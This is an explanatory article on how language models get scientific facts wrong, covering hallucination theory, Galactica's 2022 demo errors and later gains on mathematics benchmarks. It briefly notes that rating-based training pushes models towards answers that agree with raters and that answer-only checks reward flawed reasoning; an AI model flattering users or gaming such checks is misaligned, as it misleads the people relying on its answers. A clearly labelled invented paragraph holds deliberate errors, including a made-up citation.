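# Factual accuracy of generative models in science: truthfulness benchmarks and the gap with high-school mathematics

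## What counts as factual accuracy in scientific text?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Students and researchers now use such models to explain concepts, summarise papers and draft technical prose. The prose is fluent but can contain a false fact, a wrong calculation, a reference to a paper that does not exist, or a finding stated more strongly than the evidence allows. Meta withdrew Galactica, its model for scientific text, two days after releasing it in November 2022, partly because of its inaccuracy. Researchers have since built many tests to count such errors, but the counts are hard to compare, partly because the tests define errors differently.

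### Why likely text can be false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening "Water freezes at zero degrees", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "Celsius" and very low for "banana". The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text from a very large collection receives high probability. This makes wording that resembles the collection more probable, whether or not the wording is true, because no step checks sentences against the facts.

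*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes falsehoods caused by poor learning from those a model learns from its training text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123. The product is 152,643, and a model that had learned more from its examples of multiplication would presumably have come closer. GPT-3 also wrote that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. People often repeat this belief, which makes the false answer probable text, so better learning would not correct it. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods and expected them to become more frequent as models fit their training text more closely.

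Removing every error from the training text would not solve the problem either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining on error-free text still pushes a model towards errors. Their argument turns writing into a sorting task. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements from the training text and false ones chosen at random, and let the model's own probabilities sort them: a statement counts as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of plausible valid ones, the theorem states

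$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and err_sort is its error rate in the sorting task. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. The ratio of valid to false statements, |V|/|E|, is usually small too, since a person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, a model that cannot sort valid statements from false ones must write some false ones.

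How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn. A fossil's catalogue number can't be inferred from other facts, so a model that never saw the number in training can't identify it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Much of science is more like the birthdays, since many measurements appear in only one paper. The theorem covers only pretraining, and later stages of training reduce the errors.

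In those later stages, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This adds another bias, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of causes. The same review cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* argues that false statements are still avoidable, since a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible, because a model that answers "I don't know" fails to match the correct answer without saying anything false.

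### Accuracy, truthfulness and related terms

*Factual accuracy* is the share of a text's checkable claims that are true by the best available evidence. Researchers usually calculate it by counting atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can judge true or false separately. For example, "Mars has two moons and a day of about thirty hours" contains two atomic claims. The first is true, but the second is false because a Martian day lasts about 24.6 hours, so the sentence scores 50%. Splitting a whole page into atomic claims is much harder.

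*Truthfulness* is a weaker standard, requiring only that a text assert nothing false. A model asked for the mass of a dark-matter particle is truthful whether it answers "Nobody has measured it" or "No comment". Lin and colleagues accept that a model could therefore earn a perfect mark by answering "No comment" to every question, so they score informativeness separately. Truthfulness also differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it asserts nothing that it does not believe, so an honest system with a mistaken belief would still state falsehoods. It is unclear whether one can ascribe beliefs to a language model at all, but a test of truthfulness can avoid that question by checking only the model's statements.

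*Abstention* means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, as when a model asked for the body temperature of one particular *Tyrannosaurus* replies that no record could exist. Models do this less than they should. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, though it raised their accuracy on the rest. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven newer or smaller reasoning models with versions that lacked the reasoning training and also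 attributed this weakness to the reasoning training.

*Faithfulness* is agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is right. If a paper wrongly reports that a trial had 40 patients, a summary that repeats the number is faithful but false. A summary that adds the drug's correct melting point, which the paper never mentions, is unfaithful even though the addition is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about an election for mayor of London, although the article did not give the year. But more than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support, and over 90% of the material brought in from outside the article was wrong.

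*Hallucination* is the most contested of the terms. In the wide sense, it is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as that meditation activates a certain part of the nervous system "in 73% of clinical cases" when no study gives that figure. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, under which a hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, and disagreement with the world is a separate problem of factuality. For example, a model trained only on books from before 1956 would give the number of human chromosomes as 48, as textbooks then did. Under the narrow definition, that answer would be wrong but not a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers, who can repair outdated knowledge by supplying newer documents. It is less useful to readers of scientific text, because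 an outdated drug dose is dangerous whatever its origin, and because many developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders often cannot apply the narrow definition.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred predictions that a compound will dissolve in water, about seventy of the compounds should dissolve. Good calibration doesn't prove knowledge. If half the chemical statements in a list were true, a model that gave each one a 50% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a chemist tell which ones were true.

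### Five kinds of error in one paragraph

Each sentence in the following invented paragraph contains a different kind of error. The paper in the third sentence is made up, as are its authors and journal.

> Living things take in carbon-14, which decays with a half-life of about 7,530 years. A bone that keeps one eighth of its original carbon-14 has therefore passed through four half-lives. Harlan and Voss (2011, *Journal of Applied Isotope Chronology*) confirmed the method on 312 timbers. Radiocarbon dating gives the exact year in which any organism died. Laboratories also measure carbon-14 in seashells, which makes the method useful at coastal sites.

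A model that gives the wrong half-life for carbon-14 has recalled a fact incorrectly. The accepted value is about 5,730 years, and anyone with a reference table can find the mistake in a minute. The check is this quick only because the value is well known. To check a quantity that one laboratory measured once, a reader would first have to find that laboratory's paper.

"Four half-lives" is a calculation error. Half of a half of a half is one eighth, so three half-lives have passed. A reader can find the error by redoing the calculation, without looking anything up. A reader who checks each statement against a database may well miss it, because no database lists this particular bone.

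The reference to Harlan and Voss is a false citation. A search of a publication index would find no paper with that title. If the paper did exist, someone would still have to read it to check that it supports the claim, since a real paper may have nothing to do with timbers or may report the opposite result.

The paragraph's phrases "the exact year" and "any organism" overstate what radiocarbon dating can do. The method normally yields a range of years with a probability attached, and it fails on remains older than roughly 50,000 years. Because the statement is based on something true, a checker who asks only whether radiocarbon dating can establish when an organism died will accept it. To detect the error, the checker must compare the wording, including easily missed words such as "any", with the evidence. *Truthful AI* applies a strict standard, under which even a statement that is more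 likely true than not can be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

A true statement about radiocarbon dating seashells can mislead by omission. Sea water contains old carbon, so a shell can appear several hundred years older than a tree that died in the same year. Laboratories correct for this, but a reader who does not know about the correction may compare raw shell dates with charcoal dates and conclude that people settled a coast centuries before they did. Checking each statement separately cannot reveal the omission, because every statement is true. The checker needs to know what a competent account would have included, which in practice requires an expert or a list drawn up by one. *Truthful AI* excludes omissions from its main standard, narrow truthfulness, and places them under a broader ideal that it describes as too vague to enforce.

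Existing classifications cover some kinds of inaccuracy better than others. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) collects six types of error from earlier research: wrong entities, wrong relations between entities, wrong numbers, unverifiable claims, overclaims and fabricated attributions. The list has no separate category for faulty derivations or misleading omissions. This is understandable, since each of the six types applies to an identifiable claim in the text, but a model could do well on all six and still write the sentence about seashells.

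### What makes a scientific statement true

The accuracy of scientific text is usually judged against scientific consensus. Abu Ahmad and colleagues define factual scientific claims as those "considered true according to current consensus in the scientific community", together with historical facts about a topic. For most of their fields, they take that consensus from survey papers with more than a hundred citations. Relying on consensus is reasonable because evaluators cannot repeat the experiments behind every sentence. However, new studies can change the consensus, so judgments about scientific claims are less secure than judgments about trivia such as the capital of Peru.

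Scientific consensus changes, so a claim that matches it can still be wrong. For about three decades, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a count of 46 in 1956. A list of correct answers from 1950 would have marked the right number wrong. Using the newest paper as the standard is also unreliable, because new papers are sometimes wrong. *ScienceMeter* (2025), which tracks how models take up new scientific knowledge, uses GPT-4o to judge whether a model's claim is supported by the abstract of the corresponding paper. Strictly, that measures faithfulness to one paper.

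Evidence also comes in degrees. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) asks models to place climate claims on a four-step scale that combines strength of evidence with degree of agreement. The scale runs from claims with inconclusive evidence and open disagreement to claims with well-documented evidence from many sources and high consensus. The correct answer to "Is this true?" may therefore be "medium confidence", in which case an unqualified yes is an error. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) goes further and denies that the literature, especially in biology and medicine, "constitute[s] ground truth".

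The paper therefore uses three verdicts: "support", "refute" and "uncertain". No claim is accepted by default, and a claim receives "support" only if evidence establishes it. "Uncertain" applies when relevant evidence exists but does not settle the question. A test with only "support" and "refute" would mislabel those claims.

Many scientific statements hold only under unstated conditions. Abu Ahmad and colleagues illustrate a numeric error with the sentence "Water boils at 90°C at standard atmospheric pressure." Without the last four words, the sentence would still be false at sea level but true at an altitude of 3,000 metres. Whether a marker should count the shortened sentence as an error depends on which conditions a reader would assume.

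These difficulties arise when people judge claims. Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave 958 claims from two models to two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it. The annotators decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether the evidence supported it. They agreed on the second question 72% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. It was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. These results show that educated people do not all apply "true by current consensus" in the same way. They do not show how uncertain the science itself is, because annotators with doctorates might have agreed more often.

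*Truthful AI* warns that a fixed arbiter of truth could harden existing beliefs and shut out unconventional views that later prove right. The paper proposes penalising only statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. This seems sensible for scientific text, since it would penalise the half-life of 7,530 years but not a clearly labelled conjecture. It gives little guidance on disputed findings, where it is fair to require that the text report the dispute.

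Mathematics is different because a result is stated with its conditions, and the reader can check how it follows from them. Anyone can confirm that 1241 × 123 is 152,643 without consulting an expert. For longer arguments, mathematicians can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and ordinary published proofs do contain mistakes, but new data cannot invalidate a valid proof.

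A scientific calculation has only part of this security, because its inputs can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. If the invented paragraph were corrected to three half-lives but kept its false half-life of 7,530 years, it would give the bone's age as 22,590 years. The accepted half-life of 5,730 years gives 17,190. Checking the multiplication would not reveal the 5,400-year error.

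## What did Galactica get wrong?

Galactica was good at producing well-known formulas but poor at using them to solve problems, according to the test scores in its paper. Meta released the language model for scientists on 15 November 2022, along with the paper and a public demo. Users of the demo soon found other errors, in history, astronomy and formal logic, that the paper had not measured.

### How Meta built the model

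*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five versions of the model, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers hoped that such models would replace search engines as the main way people access the scientific literature. They argued that a search engine only points to documents, whereas a language model could store and combine the knowledge in them, and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request.

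Most large models of the time learned from web text that nobody had carefully selected. Taylor and colleagues chose the sources for Galactica's fairly small corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of which came from scientific papers. The corpus included 48 million papers, but only the abstracts for about 40 million of them. The rest consisted of computer code, Wikipedia and other reference works, databases of proteins and chemicals, and a small amount of filtered web text. From one large collection of papers, the team excluded rarely cited journals and whole fields such as psychology and economics. These filters selected sources, but the team could not have checked the individual claims in 48 million documents.

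The team also put special markers into the text. Some enclosed citations or protein sequences, and one pair enclosed step-by-step working. Taylor and colleagues reasoned that a model which answers a problem at once must do the whole calculation internally, while people write down intermediate results. They added about 21,500 worked problems to the corpus, with the working between the two markers. When they placed the opening marker, which they called a working-memory token, after a test question, the model wrote out its working before it answered. Some of the worked problems also contained short programs, but the team did not run programs during its tests, so the model had to predict the results of its own arithmetic.

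### Recalling mathematics and doing it

To test recall, Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica the names of 434 popular equations from five fields, in prompts such as "The formula for Bessel's differential equation is:", and a person judged whether the formula that followed was correct. They tested problem-solving with two existing benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice tests with four options per question and includes high-school mathematics. MATH contains competition problems for which the model must produce the answer itself. The table shows the results for the largest version of Galactica and for other models of the period.

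| Test | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, mathematics only | 83.5% | GPT-3: 65.4% |
| Equations, all five fields | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| High-school mathematics, direct answer | 32.6% | Chinchilla: 31.9% |
| High-school mathematics, with working-memory token | 37.0% | – |
| MATH, best result | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8%; Minerva: 33.6% |

The 83.5% is the top end of Galactica's recall. The equations were popular ones. Bessel's equation, for example, appears in much the same form in many papers, and pretraining makes such repeated text probable. The model did much worse on facts that papers rarely repeat. It named the correct constellation for only 24.2% of galaxy clusters and the correct group for 29.4% of minerals, and it correctly predicted the products of 43.1% of chemical reactions. Even among the equations, its score fell to 52.5% in statistics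 and 36.4% in economics. This pattern fits the result by Kalai and colleagues that rare facts produce more errors, although predicting reaction products also requires some chemistry.

The high-school test had 270 questions, and 32.6% means that Galactica answered 88 of them correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, or 67.5 questions on average. Whether the difference could be luck depends on how much a guesser's score varies from one attempt to another. The standard error measures this variation:

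$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{270}} \approx 0.026, \qquad \frac{0.326 - 0.25}{0.026} \approx 2.9$$

Galactica's score is therefore about 2.9 standard errors above chance. A guesser would do this well only about three times in a thousand, so the model almost certainly did better than guessing, but not by much. A student who knew the answers to 10% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 32.5% on average. With the working-memory token, Galactica's score was equivalent to that of a student who knew 16% and guessed the rest.

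Taylor and colleagues also checked whether any test questions had appeared in the training text. Three of the 270 shared a long run of words with it, and leaving them out did not change the score.

Galactica's scores of 20.4% on MATH and 32.6% on the multiple-choice test are not comparable, because guessing earns almost nothing when there are no options to choose from. The results within MATH show the gap with school mathematics more clearly. Galactica solved 29.0% of the algebra problems, 27.2% of those in prealgebra, the most elementary category, and 9.6% of those in intermediate algebra. These are its best scores, achieved with five worked examples in the prompt. With the working-memory token instead, it averaged 16.6% on MATH.

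### Why the gap was so wide

Taylor and colleagues suspected that the model lagged in high-school subjects because its corpus, which consisted mostly of papers, was biased towards graduate-level knowledge. The corpus contained little school material. Articles from Khan Academy, a website of school lessons, supplied about 7 million tokens, or less than 0.01% of the total.

The comparison with Chinchilla, a general-purpose model from DeepMind, supports this explanation for some subjects. Chinchilla scored 80.3% in high-school biology against Galactica's 69.4%, and 58.8% in high-school statistics against 41.2%. In high-school mathematics, however, Galactica was ahead by two questions out of 270. If a shortage of school-level text were the main reason for Galactica's low mathematics score, Chinchilla, which was trained on general text, should have done clearly better. Galactica did score higher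 in college mathematics (43.0%) than in high-school mathematics, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a student and fits this explanation. But the college test has only 100 questions, so the difference could well be luck.

I find it more plausible that the main obstacle was calculation.

A model can recall the quadratic formula by reproducing one familiar string of symbols, but using it to solve 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0 requires squaring −7, subtracting 24, taking the square root of 25, adding the result to 7 or subtracting it from 7, and dividing by 4. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong, and these particular numbers may never have appeared together in the training text.

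The working-memory token helped Galactica most in elementary mathematics, where the steps are simple. On this separate MMLU test of 378 questions, it raised the score from 38.1% to 54.2%. The token adds no mathematical knowledge, so many of the errors made without it must have come from answering without writing out the steps. In high-school mathematics, the token raised the number of correct answers by only 12, which is too few to rule out luck, and in abstract algebra the score fell.

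Training on selected text did not stop Galactica from choosing popular misconceptions either. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, it chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier general model from Meta. Taylor and colleagues called their result low and remarked that, since they had curated their corpus, "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task".

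That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The corpus still contained Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and some web pages, which could have included many of the misconceptions. The model may also never have learned the correct answers, since TruthfulQA covers law and finance as well as health, and scientific papers contain little information on some of these questions. The score does show that choosing reputable sources was not enough to make the model truthful. More encouragingly, Galactica's score rose with size, from 19% for the three smallest versions to 26% for the largest, although Lin and colleagues had expected imitative falsehoods to become more common as models improved.

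### What users found

The demo wrote whole articles, a task none of these tests had covered. A visitor could enter a title and get text that looked like an encyclopedia entry or a paper, often with section headings, formulas and references. Within hours, people were posting the results.

Xu, Ebner and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, a chat thread among users of Lean, shared several of these outputs. One member of the group, Johan Commelin, had asked for "Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean". The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Galactica restricted it to the case where the exponent is an odd prime p, which is a sensible simplification, and then wrote a definition equivalent to this:

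$$\text{for all } a, b, c \in \mathbb{N}: \quad p \mid (a^p + b^p - c^p) \;\Rightarrow\; p \mid a \;\text{ or }\; p \mid b \;\text{ or }\; p \mid c$$

The vertical bar means "divides", so the statement is that whenever aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ is a multiple of p, at least one of a, b and c is too. This is not Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the case where the expression equals zero, and it is false. If p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, the expression is 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, which is a multiple of 3, but neither 1 nor 2 is. In Lean, 2 − 8 is 0 for natural numbers, but 0 is also a multiple of 3, so the counterexample still works.

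The same choice of a, b and c refutes the statement for every odd prime. Fermat's little theorem, a much older result, implies that 2ᵖ − 2 is always a multiple of p. The condition therefore always holds when a = b = 1 and c = 2, but an odd prime never divides 1 or 2. Galactica wrote only a definition in Lean, with no proof to check, and Lean cannot detect that a definition does not match its name. The Lean notation therefore does not show that a computer verified the mathematics, though a reader might assume it does.

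Commelin also asked for an article on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project in which mathematicians used Lean to check a difficult modern proof. Galactica described a video game of that name, released in July 2007, in which players used Kinect to control an alien called Rex. Microsoft did not start selling the Kinect motion sensor until 2010.

Another output, an article about the apparently invented "Solomonov-Russell paradox", added two numbers incorrectly. It compared the lists {0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1} and {0.5, 0.5}, correctly gave the sum of the first as 0.4, and then stated that the second also summed to 0.4. The right answer is 1, which the article itself gave a few lines later. It attributed the discrepancy to there being two definitions of a sum, but both definitions give the same result for a short list like this. The passage is laid out as a mathematical argument, with definitions,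 two cases and a conclusion, but it relies on an error in elementary addition.

In *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more systematic than most. He checked two articles and listed what was right and wrong in them. One was about the transit of Venus, when the planet passes directly between the Earth and the Sun. The article defined the transit correctly but dated the first recorded one to 362 BC and connected it with the Greek astronomer Aristarchus of Samos, who was born about fifty years later. Davis noted that nobody observed a transit before the invention of the telescope.

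The article went on to list supposed transit years. Of the 41 between 1545 and 1639, only 1631 and 1639 are right. The article also dated the last known transit to 1882, just above a heading about the transit of 2004. Davis objected that there are only two transits in a century, eight years apart. This is slightly off, because pairs are more than a hundred years apart and the twentieth century had no transits, but his objection to the list stands.

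For his other test, Davis asked for an article on the "experiment to determine gravitational constant". Galactica instead generated one about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of general relativity. The article called the satellite "GP-B" and included a warning not to confuse it with Gravity Probe B. It described the physicist Leonard Schiff as a graduate student at Princeton in 1960 who later became a professor at the University of Maryland. Davis found that Schiff had received his doctorate from MIT in 1937 and had never taught at Maryland. According to the article, NASA cancelled an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, in 1966, but NASA in fact launched it in 1976.

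Some of the article was true. Schiff did propose the experiment, Francis Everitt did lead it, and the description of what it tested was correct. The errors were mostly in the dates, places and events that connected these people. A reader who knows a little about the subject will recognise the names and may therefore trust the rest.

Vice reported that Galactica credited real researchers with papers that did not exist, and that the demo returned nothing for some queries, including "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said that all the answers he received were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of language models, worried that students would use such text to fool their teachers.

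These examples don't give an error rate, because users chose what to ask and what to post, and a ridiculous article is more fun to share than a correct one. At least one person posted an unedited Galactica article on the numerical representation of words that was broadly accurate. To estimate how often the model was wrong, someone would have had to pick topics without knowing the results and check every claim in every article.

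### Did the critics misuse it?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought many of the tests were unfair. He told Davis that Galactica was meant to help scientists write papers by filling in text, suggesting references and building tables of results. Authors still had to supply the substance and stay in control. Davis answered that in that case the demo should not have invited people to submit titles for wiki articles. LeCun asked whether screwdriver makers should have to prevent people from hammering nails with screwdrivers. Davis said no, but that they shouldn't advertise screwdrivers for that purpose.

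Davis was right about the wiki articles, because he had used the demo as its makers suggested. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) quotes Meta's claim that the model could "solve math problems" and "generate Wiki articles". LeCun had announced that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The paper by Taylor and colleagues includes a wiki article written by Galactica as a sample. Davis also offered to try a better method if the makers described one and it seemed significant.

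LeCun made a stronger case against some other tests in comments on *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He called Galactica a "super predictive keyboard" and complained about people who had asked it for text on the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass. He wrote that condemning the model for the results was like banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Gelman replied that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, such prompts were a legitimate way to find them.

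After the demo had closed, the blog AI Weirdness tried both kinds of question on a smaller version of the model. When asked how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission, the model answered 28. LeCun could fairly call that a trick question, but the blog also fairly replies that people have to name what they are searching for, and that a tool is of little use if it reports finding things whether or not they exist. The model's errors on ordinary questions are harder to dismiss. It gave the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which the blog's author put at roughly a billion times too high. It also counted 17 spacecraft flybys of Pluto, when there has been one.

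A scientist who used Galactica as a predictive keyboard would presumably notice many such errors, at least in a familiar field. Checking the dates it got wrong for Schiff's career would still take time. Nobody tested how well this would work in practice. Taylor and colleagues mention only that they used Galactica to suggest citations and topics for their own paper and to help with the abstract and conclusion.

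The paper was more cautious than the advertising, but less so than one might expect. Its limitations section mentions the restriction to open-access sources, a bias towards citing popular papers, and the model's failure to capture three-dimensional geometry, which matters in chemistry. It also advises against using Galactica for general knowledge outside science. It does not list false statements in the model's own writing, which come up briefly in the review of earlier research and again under future work, where Taylor and colleagues write that "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual". A commenter on Gelman's post quoted a plainer warning from the model card, a document released with the model, which described Galactica as "often prone to hallucination" and offered no guarantee of truthful output. Meta had therefore disclosed the problem, but its list of abilities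 and LeCun's announcement did not hint at it.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November, two days after the launch, or three by the count of most press reports, which included both dates. The models remained available to researchers. LeCun wrote at the time that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". In his comments on Gelman's post, he added that the team behind Galactica, not Meta's management, had decided to withdraw the demo because the reaction had distressed the team. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, emphasized to VentureBeat that the company had withdrawn it so that people would not be misled into using it. Both accounts may be true. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supported the research but argued that Meta should have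 assessed the risks more thoroughly before opening the demo.

Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. She may be right, but the interview contains no figure to support this. Taylor and colleagues had not measured it either. They scored equations, exam answers and citations, but did not count the true and false claims in articles the model wrote.

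## Has the gap with high-school mathematics closed?

Leading models have closed the gap with high-school mathematics on the usual tests. In 2022, Galactica did little better than chance on high-school mathematics questions. By September 2026, the strongest model solved almost every problem in a set that takes mathematicians hours or days. Developers achieved this by making models write out their working, letting them run programs, and training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is less clear how well models calculate without a program, and whether they are now better at mathematics than at recalling facts.

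### Reciting a formula and using it

A model can recite a formula that is familiar from its training text, as Galactica did with popular equations, but using a formula requires a series of calculations. Research papers are a poor source for learning these calculations because they leave out steps that their readers can fill in. A paper may move from one equation to the next with "a short calculation gives", even if the calculation takes a page. A model trained on that paper learns that the second equation tends to follow the first, but the steps between them are missing from the text. Textbooks and homework sites include more of these steps.

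Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. For 50 steps,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step therefore fails on about four in ten such problems. Cutting its error rate per step to 0.1% reduces the failures to about one in twenty. Modest per-step gains like this may partly explain why scores on long problems can rise so quickly.

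In practice, the error rate per step can rise as a calculation gets longer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, got over 80% of 10-digit additions right without a calculator, but only "over 20%" of 18-digit additions. If every digit carried the same independent risk of error, 80% accuracy over ten digits would imply about 67% over eighteen, so the individual steps must also have become less reliable in the longer sums.

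Minerva's mistakes suggest that it had less trouble recalling facts than reasoning and calculating. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 competition problems that a small version of the model got wrong and a larger one got right. They attributed 82 of the errors to incorrect reasoning, 70 to incorrect calculation, 16 to incorrect facts, and four to mathematical objects that the model had made up. The sample excludes problems that the larger model also failed to solve, so harder problems might give a different mix of errors.

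Recall still matters in calculation. Minerva's solutions relied on memorised square roots and trigonometric identities, and a model that recalls one of these incorrectly will get a wrong answer even if its other steps are correct.

### What developers changed

The first change was to have the model write its intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Galactica's working-memory token was one version of this. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that a model could write out similar steps without special training if the examples in its prompt included them. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from about 18% to 57%.

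The second change was in the training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues created Minerva by training PaLM further on a collection with 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. Nearly half of the mix came from web pages containing formulas, nearly half from scientific papers, and the remaining 5% from general text. They preserved the mathematical notation when cleaning the web pages. The extra training raised PaLM's score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6%, compared with 20.4% for Galactica. A version of Minerva about half as large as Galactica scored 27.6%, so size alone does not explain Minerva's lead.

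Minerva scored even higher when it generated many solutions to each problem and the most common final answer was used. With 64 solutions per problem, this majority vote raised the largest model's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. With 40 per problem, it raised the model's GSM8K score from 58.8% to 78.5%.

Majority voting works because a model's wrong attempts usually scatter across many different answers. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. One attempt will probably fail, but a vote over many attempts will almost certainly succeed. Voting does not correct a consistent misunderstanding, however. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 40% of its attempts, the vote will select that answer.

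Minerva could often produce a sound solution but had no means of identifying it, and majority voting missed many of its correct answers. When the 62-billion-parameter model tried each MATH problem 256 times, at least one attempt gave the correct answer on 84.5% of the problems, while the majority vote was correct on only 43.4%. Some of the extra successes reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the 84.5% figure would stay above 68% without them.

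Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes use of those occasional successes. The model writes many solutions to each of a set of problems with known answers, and a program checks every final answer against the answer key, so nobody has to mark the solutions by hand. The training algorithm makes the successful solutions more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so. After many rounds, the model favours ways of working that tend to end in correct answers. This training adjusts the model's parameters according to whether its answer was right, whereas pretraining only makes its text resemble other text.

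In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this kind of training to a general model without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, a program that checks only the final answer will also reward bad reasoning that happens to produce the correct one.

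Letting the model run code deals with another source of error, arithmetic. The model writes a short program, a computer executes it, and the result goes back into the text. To multiply 1241 by 123, the model only has to write the expression correctly. Running code doesn't fix a calculation that was set up incorrectly, though. If the model uses a circle's diameter where the formula needs its radius, the answer will be wrong even though the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

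### From duck eggs to research problems

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in 2021. In one of its best-known problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must work out her daily income ($18). Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on problems of this kind, while OpenAI's system scored 55%, which delighted the company's researchers. By 2023, OpenAI's best model passed the same test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

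Models took a little longer to score highly on MATH. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%, and in January 2025 DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model on a 500-problem subset. By July 2025, ordinary school exams were of little use for assessing the best models. That month, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students.

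Researchers turned to harder problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The hardest section, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, gives the best score on the day of the announcement as 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems.

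| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.25% | original |
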